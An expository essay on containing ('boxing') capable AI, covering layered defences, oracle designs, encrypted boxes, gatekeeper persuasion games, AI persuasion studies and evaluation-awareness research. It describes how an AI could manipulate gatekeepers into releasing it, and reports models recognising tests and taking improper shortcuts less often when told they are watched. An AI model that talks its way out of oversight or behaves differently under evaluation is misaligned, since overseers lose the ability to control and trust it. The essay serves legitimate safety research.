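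The two calculations describe different boxes. Four good layers would give the 1 in 10,000 risk, but thirty poor ones leave a risk of 1 in 24 each time the AI seriously tries to escape. After sixteen such attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about even. The thirty poor layers would bring the risk per question down to 1 in 10,000 only if the AI made an attempt on just one question in about 424. Poor layers are therefore much more useful against an AI that seldom tries to escape.

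### When the layers fail together

All of this multiplication assumes that one layer's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. Suppose instead that on 5% of occasions some shared flaw defeats every layer at once, and that on the other 95% the thirty measures fail independently, as before. The total chance of failure is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.042 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%, more than twice the original figure. Adding more measures of the same kind can never bring it below 5%.

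The same flaw weakens the better box far more. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10,000 attempts without the shared flaw, but with it they do so about 5% of the time, 500 times as often. A fifth layer with the same flaw would barely change this, but one that the flaw didn't affect would cut the risk to 2.5% even if it failed half the time.

Layers of defence add less protection when they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make this argument about techniques for giving AI systems good goals. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures are independent, but a one in ten chance if their failures are perfectly correlated. Comparing seven techniques against seven possible causes of failure, they tentatively found that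 the techniques shared many of the causes, especially the cheapest techniques, which all rely on the standard way of training models. They didn't study boxes, but cheap containment may well have a similar problem, because several software barriers often depend on the same processor and operating system.

The most worrying shared cause is the AI's own ability. Turchin reports Yudkowsky's objection that an agent powerful enough to get past one stage may be powerful enough to get past them all. Turchin's own estimates seem to reflect this. He lists eleven ways of isolating an AI. If each failed independently 90% of the time, at least one would contain the AI 69% of the time. Yet he gave boxing about a 10% chance of working. One possible explanation is that an AI testing the box has already beaten the inner defences and is therefore probably more capable than average, in which case the layers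 aren't independent.

People are another shared cause of failure, since the same small team may install every barrier, maintain it and decide when to switch it off. An IAEA technical document lists human failure first among the failures that could affect several levels of a nuclear plant's defences. The measures can also interfere with each other. Turchin proposes encrypting an AI's code so that it can't understand and improve itself, but he also wants observers to be able to read its reasoning easily, and he acknowledges that these aims conflict. Operators therefore can't simply install all thirty measures and multiply their individual chances of failure to estimate the overall risk.

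The nuclear industry has learned from experience that a single cause can defeat several layers of defence. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the engineered systems at Fukushima held up remarkably well even beyond the conditions they were built for, but the tsunami was an overwhelming common cause of failure that the plant's basic defence in depth couldn't handle. A safety layer can even start the accident. Turchin notes that the emergency rods at Chernobyl briefly increased the reaction they were supposed to stop.

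Common-cause failures are rare, so nuclear regulators pool their records of them through an international project, described in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). Nobody has a comparable record for boxes holding highly capable AI, so the 5% above is as much a guess as Turchin's 90%. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) diagrams the ways containment could fail but gives no probabilities, because many of the quantities were too uncertain. Unlike Turchin's multiplication, the diagram includes the possibility that developers never use a box, perhaps because they think it wouldn't work or because they want their AI to gain power.

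Turchin thought his model could help with an AI around or below human level, and perhaps stop it from becoming superintelligent, but wouldn't hold a superintelligence. His intuitive guess was that an AI equal to about ten people working together might be safe to use, while one equal to more than a thousand would break most of the defences. The model assumes a single program on one computer, so it doesn't apply to a swarm of programs spread over many machines or to an AI with human partners. Even a suitable AI would eventually get out if people used it for long enough.

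Some disasters don't involve an escape. An AI might sincerely advise generals that a first nuclear strike is worth the risk. In another case, which Turchin borrows from the novelist Stanisław Lem, an AI changes the composition of toothpaste to solve an ecological problem by lowering human fertility over many years. A system that watches for a sudden betrayal would not detect either case.

Turchin listed his measures without considering their cost, but he later estimated that a full system could take years of work and billions of dollars, and might be obsolete as soon as a new kind of AI appeared. He also worried that a good box might encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments, much as he thought helmets encourage riders to go faster.

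## Limiting what the AI can say and know

An AI confined by walls, shielding and guards still has one deliberate channel to the outside, because people have to ask it questions and read its answers. Operators can restrict both what the AI tells them and what it learns about them and their world.

### Answering questions and nothing else

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines oracles, AIs that only answer questions, because making a superintelligence safe in general had proved considerably harder than people expected. An oracle needs no robot, bank account or internet connection. If chemists ask one which of ten compounds would make the best drug, they still decide whether to make the compound and whom to give it to. Armstrong and his colleagues thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

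Even an AI that could only answer questions would be dangerous, because an answer can change what people do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions blackmail, bribery, pretended benevolence, and answers whose side effects eventually lead to the AI's release.

An oracle can also cause trouble when it isn't trying to escape. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an oracle programmed to give whichever answer is most likely to come true. If it has enough freedom in how it phrases the answer, it may pick a phrasing that makes the answer come true. For example, a trusted oracle that predicts a bank will fail could cause a run that ruins the bank. People who ask about future risks usually want warnings that let them prevent the harm, but an oracle scored on accuracy loses reward whenever a warning helps them do so.

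### What a bit count measures

One way to limit an oracle is to cap the length of its answers. A bit is a choice between two possibilities, so a 20-bit answer selects one of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits, the same as 125 characters of ordinary computer text.

The count limits how many different messages the operators could receive. Suppose that one in a million possible messages would lead to disaster if somebody read it, and that these messages are randomly distributed. With 5 bits, the AI has 32 messages to choose from, and the chance that at least one is disastrous is about 0.003%. With 20 bits, it has about a million, and the chance is about 65%. If there is a disastrous message among them, a capable AI that wants the disaster would choose it. Each extra bit doubles the number of messages the AI can search through.

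The number of bits in a message doesn't limit how much harm it can do, since one trusted "yes" can be enough for a release. It also doesn't measure the content that the message selects. Twenty bits can pick out one book from a library of a million. If people wrote the books, the AI has contributed only the choice, but if the AI wrote them, the reader also receives everything it wrote in the chosen book.

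The count is correct only if the operators also keep everything else about the answer constant, including when it arrives. An oracle that can say yes, say no or stay silent has three possible outputs, and a thousand such responses carry up to 1,585 bits.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted oracles that would be safe however intelligent they were. They assumed that at least one available answer would eventually lead to the oracle's release, and that release would bring it the greatest possible reward. Under these assumptions, an oracle that maximises reward will give that answer even if its box is perfect.

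If the operators always shut the oracle down before reading its answer, it gains nothing by manipulating them. But it also gains nothing by being right. The counterfactual oracle gets around this by rewarding some of the answers that nobody reads:

1. The operators ask for a quantity that they will be able to measure later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
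3. Occasionally, a chance event hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true figure, compares it with the answer and issues the reward.
4. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the operators read the answer.

In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where F is the true figure and o is the oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if the answer is hidden (an "erasure") and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. Minus the squared error, −(F − o)², is one such rule. If a profit is equally likely to be 100 or 140, answering 120 gives an average score of −400, while answering 100 gives −800.

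Since the oracle earns reward only after an erasure, its best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An answer that would get the oracle released earns nothing, because the episode has ended by the time anyone sees the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on 26 fictional companies. Each company earned a fixed profit if nobody saw the prediction. If people saw it, the company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. When people read that prediction, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the oracle is wrong by 1.8.

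Removing the incentive to manipulate introduces that error. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on answers people read would do best to predict 10.5 for the same company, because the prediction would make itself true (4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5). The self-fulfilling answer is harmless here, but it might not be if the quantity were the number of casualties in a war.

In the experiment, the oracle's error fell to zero on hidden answers but not on published ones. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, far too simple to plan an escape. The result therefore confirms what the reward trains an oracle to predict, but doesn't test whether a capable AI would leave its operators alone.

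The design assumes that the oracle cares only about reward within the current episode and cannot manipulate the automatic scoring. The oracle must also have no influence over which answers the system hides, since it may prefer one outcome to the other. Each question must have a result that the system can check without anyone having seen the answer. For instance, operators who ask whether a medical treatment works must be willing to test it even when they never see the prediction.

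Erased answers have to stay hidden. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first oracle may anticipate this and adjust its answer to account for people reading the second oracle's answer. The operators may therefore have to go without an answer they badly need. The oracle also gets feedback only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it takes about 100,000 questions to produce 1,000 scores.

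*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model of the world that the oracle uses to choose its answer. The oracle plans as if nobody will read its answer, but the operators read every one, so no answers are lost. However, designers must be able to specify the model the oracle plans with. That is much harder with a large neural network, whose model of the world, if it has one, is spread across billions of learned numbers.

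### The low-bandwidth oracle

Some questions are useful only if people act on the answer and see what happens. For these, Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers its operators have judged safe. The oracle still has an incentive to escape, but the list contains no answer that would free it.

Suppose the list names five companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. The oracle picks one, the operators read the answer and act on it, and at the end of the week they give the reward

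R = (5 − rank) / 4,

where rank is the chosen company's place among the five. The oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0.75 if it comes second and 0 if it comes last. The episode then ends.

People read the answer before the result is known, so the answer can again become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose that company A's shares would rise 10% and B's 6% if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a company adds three percentage points to its rise. Naming B brings its rise only to 9%, so A is the best answer whichever company the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". If B's shares would have risen 8%, naming B brings the rise to 11% and puts B first. The oracle then gets full reward for naming either company, so it can choose between them for reasons of its own.

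The operators can score answers even when they can't say exactly what they are looking for. To find the most promising of several research projects, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice does. The judgement of the results can be entirely subjective, as long as the oracle can predict it.

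Safety depends on the list of allowed answers. The operators may not know how long a message can be before it becomes dangerous, so they have to estimate the limit and keep messages well below it. The oracle must also optimize only for the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

Using several oracles raises the same problem. Suppose the operators consider 5 bits safe but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask each of two oracles for half the answer. This is safe if they can check the first half, give the reward and shut down that oracle before running the other. If they can check only the complete answer, both oracles stand to gain from a release, and each could supply half of a harmful message. A low-bandwidth oracle therefore works best on problems that people can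 divide into small steps and check as they go.

### An AI that runs encrypted

Neither design stops the AI from affecting the world through its computer's heat, power use and radio waves. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes running the AI in encrypted form, so that nobody without the key can learn anything from these effects.

His proposal uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data it can't read. A worker without the secret key can carry out complicated processing, and the result is encrypted too (Gentry, 2010, *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*). In a toy version for addition, the data's owner encrypts each number by multiplying it by a secret key of 7, so 3 and 5 become 21 and 35. Someone who doesn't know the key can add them to get 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get 8. This cipher would be easy to break,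 and a real scheme has to support every kind of computation.

To use the box, the operators generate a public key that encrypts and a secret key that decrypts, and they keep the secret key well away from the computer that will run the AI. They encrypt the AI's program and all the data it needs, and the computer runs the program in encrypted form. Once the AI has produced an output, the operators destroy the AI. The computer then applies a test they chose in advance to the still-encrypted output, and they decrypt a single bit that shows whether the output passed. If it failed, they decrypt nothing else.

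Christiano argued by contradiction that this would contain the AI. If the encrypted AI could affect its surroundings in a way that a feasible computation could detect, someone could tell it from an encrypted harmless program without the key, which the encryption is supposed to make impossible. The argument covers effects that the designers never thought of, so it avoids Lampson's problem of having to list every channel. It relies on the unproved assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and on the key staying secret. Christiano acknowledged that the computer handling the key might leak it.

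The scheme also requires a lot of computation. Christiano called the known methods very inefficient, though he expected them to improve. He imagined an AI that needed a couple of hours to do its work. If encryption slowed it by a factor of 1,000, two hours would become 83 days, and at a factor of a million they would become 228 years. More than a decade later, *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) was still only a plan, written by someone who had begun learning the mathematics four months earlier. Perfect secrecy means that the encrypted text reveals nothing even to an opponent with unlimited computing power.

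Encryption protects people only until they decrypt the answer. If the problem has one correct solution that a computer can check, such as the prime factors of a number, the AI can do little except solve it or refuse. If 1,024 solutions would pass the test, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. An essay on economic policy has no such test, so people would have to read it.

Christiano's own, more ambitious example was to have a hostile AI design a friendly one and an automatic test certify the result. A commenter thought it very unlikely that developers would ever be able to certify a mind designed by a hostile superintelligence but not to build a friendly one themselves. Christiano replied that checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so the AI could supply the proof along with the design. Checking the proof still requires a precise definition of "friendly",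 and he admitted that writing one might be as hard as the original problem.

His follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), describes a hypothetical genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter the owner designs. Even a perfect filter can't force the genie to say anything useful. Likewise, a box can block an AI's harmful answers, but whether the AI gives useful ones depends on what it stands to gain.

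### Keeping the AI ignorant

The operators can also restrict the information the AI receives, so that it lacks the knowledge it would need to plan an escape or manipulate people. The most thorough version is to keep the AI in a simulated world like the one Chalmers proposed.

Some tasks require little knowledge of the world outside the box. A program that proves theorems needs to know the rules of logic, but nothing about its operators. A system that forecasts elections or advises hospitals has to know a good deal about people. Its operators can still withhold particular facts, including the layout of the box, the names of the staff and the details of the monitoring, but they can't withhold the general knowledge that people run computers and test AI systems.

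Language models already have that knowledge from their training text, which includes research papers about how people test AI systems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites research suggesting that models may score as safer if they know how evaluations work, even when they never mention being tested. Developers could remove such papers from the training data, but a capable model might still work out from the rest of the data that somebody would want to test it.

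### Whether an AI would notice the simulation

Laboratories routinely put AI systems into small artificial situations, such as an invented company with fake emails and a fake database, though simulated worlds in Chalmers's sense don't exist yet. If models can tell these situations from real work, a more elaborate simulation may not fool a more capable AI for long.

Current models can often tell when they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the problem, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the company's finding that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily notice made-up data, inconsistent replies from the tools they use, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain response. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to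 ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

Infobae also describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models in a safety test with the same models in roughly similar real programming work. The models' written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of cases in the safety test and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use. The models clearly distinguished the two settings, though they sometimes misclassified real work as a test.

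A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to what it has noticed. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus. When the institute asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. But unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of cases, so counting only those would have made the newer model seem less aware.

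Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, therefore examined the internal activity of six models. They gave each model pairs of prompts, one saying it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator, and measured how its internal activity differed. They then tested whether the same difference separated real conversations from items in an honesty benchmark. Given a random pair with one of each, this measure ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% for guessing. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in style, so the measure may partly reflect style rather than anything like a belief about being tested.

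The Olmo models in the study showed some of this separation before their developers trained them to act as assistants. It therefore comes at least partly from general training on text, which makes it hard to avoid.

Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test. The symbol appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU, a well-known set of exam questions, but in only 7.7% of answers to real chats. It almost never appeared in a set of staged workplace scenarios, although the original model had voiced suspicion in 13.5% of those. The trained model seems to recognise exam questions much better than staged situations, which is somewhat encouraging for people who build simulations. But none of the methods the researchers tried for reading the model's awareness from its internal activity worked reliably, so operators can't yet check whether a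 simulation has fooled the AI inside it.

Recognising a test matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) says this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an improper shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an extra line told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also shows how the model responds to being told about a test, which is different from noticing one unaided.

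Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. In Hsu and Arnesen's study of whether models respect warnings, all six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models that worked out what the test measured succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they matched the test to real use only approximately. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the company had found only modest effects on behaviour.

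Each of these models began with extensive knowledge of the real world and noticed that a particular situation looked staged, not that its whole world was a simulation. An AI raised entirely inside a simulated world would have no real world to compare it with, so the evidence bears less on Chalmers's proposal than on the sandboxes in use now. For those sandboxes, it is fairly damaging to any plan that depends on the AI not knowing where it is. A sandbox's restrictions on files and networks still apply if the AI knows it is in one, but tests run inside it become less reliable if the AI recognises them. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

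### A system that only explains

If developers can't keep a capable AI ignorant of people, they might try to build one that has no use for what it knows. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system, called "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, founded the non-profit LawZero the same year to pursue the idea.

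The proposed system has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. Both track uncertainty, so the system answers with a probability rather than a confident statement. If two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a bridge a 2% chance of collapsing this year while the other gives it 10%, the system should answer 6% instead of choosing whichever theory sounds more convincing.

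Like an oracle, a Scientist AI answers questions and leaves the actions to others. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with an AI that has a motive to escape, and arrange its rewards or its answers so that the motive does no harm. Bengio and colleagues want a system that has no goals in the world, so they don't need to limit the length of its answers or hide some of them. They also suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action will cause harm, and block the action if that chance is too high.

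The main doubt is whether training a very capable predictor would produce one without goals. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan rather than a finished system, so it can't settle this. Even an honest predictor can influence what it predicts once people read its answers, so developers would still have to decide whether to ask what will happen or what would happen if nobody read the answer. Users could also turn the predictor into part of an agent just by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve some aim and then carrying out the answer.

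## The person who can open the box

A boxed AI is useful only if somebody reads its output, and Chalmers feared that it might persuade a reader who can open the box to let it out. However good the shielding and software are, they won't contain the AI if that reader releases it.

This argument implies an upper limit on the strength of a box. How low that limit is depends on how easily the AI can change a reader's mind and on what the reader can do afterwards. A technician who reads the answers but can't change the network settings is less of a risk than a director who can do both.

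People who plan to test an AI and then release it can't simply refuse every request, the way a jailer can. In 2002, Yudkowsky was arguing with people who wanted to keep an AI boxed "until it convinces us that it's Friendly". They would have to distinguish good reasons for release from ones that merely sound good, and the AI might be far better at producing both than they are at telling them apart.

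### Opening the box and following its advice

Someone who never decides to release an AI may still advance its goals by acting on its advice, as the jailers in Vinge's thought experiment do with their prisoner's. If a hospital buys drugs according to a boxed AI's plan, the AI influences patients' treatment even though nobody has opened the box.

An organisation rarely has to decide whether to release an AI, so it can set procedures for that decision. People follow the AI's advice routinely, because they run it to get advice. A gatekeeper who firmly refuses to release the AI could therefore still be careless about following its advice.

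### Yudkowsky's game

The best-known evidence about gatekeepers comes from a role-playing game. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) described a sceptic who says he could always refuse to let a boxed AI out. The sceptic's opponent offers to play the AI in a private chat and pay him $10 if he holds out.

Under Yudkowsky's published rules, the two players talk by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including refusal, but has to keep talking. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses it, so typing the words by mistake doesn't count. Both players keep the conversation secret unless they agree otherwise.

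Under the rules, the AI player also doesn't win just by getting the gatekeeper to accept a design that a real AI could use to get loose. *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* shows how much influence this leaves out. The gatekeeper won under the rules, even though the writer, playing the AI, got access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had tiny robots released into the atmosphere.

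Yudkowsky played the AI in five games and was released in three. Nathan Russell released him in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean released him that July, with $20 at stake. He described the three later games in *Shut up and do the impossible!* He played them because people offered him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

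Other people have played too. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reported winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after losing an earlier attempt. Tuxedage then played the AI twice more to find out whether the win as the AI was luck, and lost both times. One of those games lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper describes releasing a player called Ra with no money at stake.

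| AI player | Games | Releases | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | He would have paid $10 and $20 for losing |
| Yudkowsky, later | 3 | 1 | Gatekeepers staked thousands of dollars |
| Justin Corwin | 26 | Many, but not all | No time limit; he approached the gatekeepers himself |
| Fjoelsvider | 1 | 0 | Tuxedage was the gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage, after an earlier loss | 3 | 1 | In one of the losses, $300 to play and $750 more for a win |
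| Ra | 1 | 1 | No money at stake |

### What the games can show

Yudkowsky's second opponent had said he couldn't imagine anything that even a superhuman AI could say to make him let it out, but he then released Yudkowsky, who was playing the AI. Even one such release supports Yudkowsky's stated point that being unable to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that nobody else can.

These games don't show how often a gatekeeper would give in. Three releases in five games are compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers were a random sample. They weren't, because Yudkowsky's gatekeepers came to him and Corwin chose his. The results are also weak evidence that larger stakes made Yudkowsky's later opponents firmer. If his three wins and two losses had come in random order, he would still have won the first two games 30% of the time. Yudkowsky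 treated such results as anecdotes.

The secrecy makes the games even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky kept his conversations private so that readers couldn't look at them and say they wouldn't have been convinced. That worry is fair, but the secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real guard. He has said only that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

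Players disagree about whether a real guard would be easier or harder to persuade than someone playing the role. One contributor to *AI box role plays* argues that a real guard should be harder to persuade, because a real mistake could destroy the world. Another replies that a player can win by ignoring every consequence within the story, while a real guard might open the box if that seemed better for everyone. Both are right about the incentives, since a real guard has much more to lose from a bad release and much more to gain from a good one than a player does.

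*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* objects that the AI-box games used the wrong guards. Its author doubts that Yudkowsky could talk a prison guard into releasing him within a few hours, and suggests that people who enjoy strange arguments about AI and readily change their minds may be unusually bad at guarding one. The essay recommends using people with simple, firm moral beliefs instead. A commenter replied that prisoners usually have little to offer, while a guard who frees one faces almost certain punishment. An AI could offer far more. Even so, the objection is a good reason not to assume that trained guards would fail as often as the players did.

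A human always played the AI, so the AI player's losses are less reassuring than they look. A much more capable AI with more time might talk its way out even if a human can't in two hours.

### How persuasive AI is now

Researchers have since measured AI persuasion directly, though not on people guarding a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

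The AI systems raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. They also beat every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

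The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with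 the share of claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. On average, people gave 21.3 pence more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new donation.

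These participants had no particular reason to resist, and they lost at most £1 by changing their minds. A guard, by contrast, knows that the AI may want to get out, and could lose a job or much more by releasing it. A 13-point shift in someone's opinion of a policy also falls far short of a decision to break the main rule of their work.

Just knowing that the writer is an AI may not protect a guard much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But a label is weaker than a warning that the writer is trying to get something dangerous from the guard, and their study didn't test such a warning.

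Other differences favour the AI. A guard might talk to the same system every day for months, which nobody in the study did. The AI might also be far more capable than the models in the study. Averages are of limited use because a single release is enough. Persuasion fades, but that doesn't help if the guard acts the same afternoon.

The study is strong evidence that current AI can influence readers through text better than skilled humans can, but only weak evidence that a trained and warned guard would open a box. The games were a more direct test of that, but a much less careful one.

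### Taking the decision away from one person

Yudkowsky's gatekeeper decides alone, but a laboratory could use more than one. In a 2011 discussion called *AI in a box*, one contributor suggested several gatekeepers with strongly opposed beliefs, who must all agree before they release the AI. An argument that appeals to one person's convictions should then put off somebody else. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread on a role-playing game's forum, Byzantine Laser compared this with the layers of guards in a prison. A guard who wants to help a prisoner also has to get past a colleague at the front door who hardly knows the prisoner, and knowing this makes the first guard less likely to try.

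How much this helps depends on who holds the keys. Suppose each of 20 employees has a 5% chance of giving in during a year, independently of the others. If any one of them can open the box, the chance that somebody does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. If any two of them can open it together, the chance is still about 26%, because the AI needs to win over only two people out of 20. If the same two named people both have to agree, it drops to 0.05², or 0.25%. A laboratory that introduces a two-person rule but gives keys to everyone loses most of the benefit.

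Like other layers of defence, gatekeepers may fail together, since the AI could find one argument that persuades them all, such as that a rival laboratory is about to release something worse. The contributor who proposed opposed gatekeepers also worried that an AI might communicate secretly with one or two of them. Even if several people must approve a release, one of them may still be able to act alone on the AI's advice.

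A laboratory could instead require a delay between deciding to release the AI and releasing it. If persuasion fades, a gatekeeper might reconsider after a few weeks away from the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give this some support, but the researchers followed up with people only after several months, so a much shorter delay may achieve little. The gatekeeper also has to stop talking to the AI during the delay, or the AI can renew the effect. A delay is hardest to keep when waiting seems dangerous, and an AI that wants to get out has a strong incentive to claim that waiting is dangerous.

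Operators can also add delay by slowing the conversation. In the study, the AI lost its lead over the champion debaters when researchers limited both its speed and the length of its replies, but it was still about as persuasive as they were. The study didn't test the limits separately, so it doesn't show which mattered more. Reducing an AI's persuasiveness to that of a champion debater is an improvement, but that level isn't obviously safe.

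The people who talk to the AI don't need the power to release it. Another contributor to the forum thread pointed out that psychologists talk to prisoners without holding the keys to their cells. Byzantine Laser wanted to give control of the computers, especially their links to the outside, to people with little or no contact with the AI. The AI would then have to persuade someone it can't talk to, using only what the person assigned to report its words passes on.

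This is probably the most useful change, because it removes the situation the game describes. But the people with the keys still have to learn about the AI from somebody, and a colleague whose judgement they trust can pass on the AI's case without meaning to. A reply in the same thread adds that somebody could free the AI without keys, by running a program it wrote on a connected computer or building something it designed. A laboratory that separates the two jobs also needs rules about what the people who talk to the AI can do with its answers.

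Operators could avoid conversation by accepting only answers from a fixed list or by having software score the AI's work so that nobody reads it. This leaves the AI very little room to persuade anyone, but it also means nobody can ask it for advice or for an explanation of what it did.

The ban also has to be complete. Yudkowsky later described a harder version of his game, in which the gatekeeper can destroy the AI at any time after seeing one sentence from it. He hadn't played this version, but thought he would have a reasonable chance against a gatekeeper who believed they could keep a superhuman AI boxed. That is only his guess, and his two losses give some reason to doubt it.

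## Whether containment can be proved to work

Estimates of how well gatekeepers, air gaps and software barriers would hold a capable AI depend heavily on guesswork, so a mathematical proof that containment works would be welcome. In 2021, computer scientists published a result that seems to rule out such a proof. Other researchers have proved that a real operating system keeps programs apart. The two results are compatible because the first is about predicting what a program will do, while the second is about limiting what it can do.

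### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. A program that counts down from ten clearly halts, and one that keeps adding 1 forever clearly doesn't. A harder case is a program that searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have neither found such a number nor proved that none exists, so nobody knows whether this program halts.

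Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Suppose a checker could do this. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of the checker's answer, looping forever if the answer is that it will halt and halting if the answer is that it will loop forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

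### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applied Turing's result to AI. It defined the harming problem as deciding, for any program R and input D, whether running R on D will harm humans. In the containment problem, a controller must solve the harming problem, then block the run if it is harmful and allow it otherwise.

Their proof turns a perfect harm-checker into a halting checker:

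1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I in isolation harms nobody.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and, if that ever finishes, carries out an instruction that harms humans.
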